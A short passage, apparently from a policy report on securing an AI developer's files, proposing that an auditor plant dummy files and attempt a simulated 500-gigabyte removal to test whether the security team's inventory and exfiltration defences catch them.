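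An outside auditor could test the inventory by hiding harmless dummy files around the developer's network, adding their hashes to the search list, and asking the security team to find them. As with random chip checks, if the auditor placed 59 files at random and the team found them all, that would be good evidence that the search misses fewer than 5 per cent of similar files. The auditor could also try to send a 500-gigabyte dummy file out of the building, much like the removal attempts that RAND recommends at SL4, and see how far it got before someone stopped it. A thief would choose hiding places more carefully than at random, so the auditor should put some of the dummy files in former employees' storage, temporary folders and partners' backup systems.
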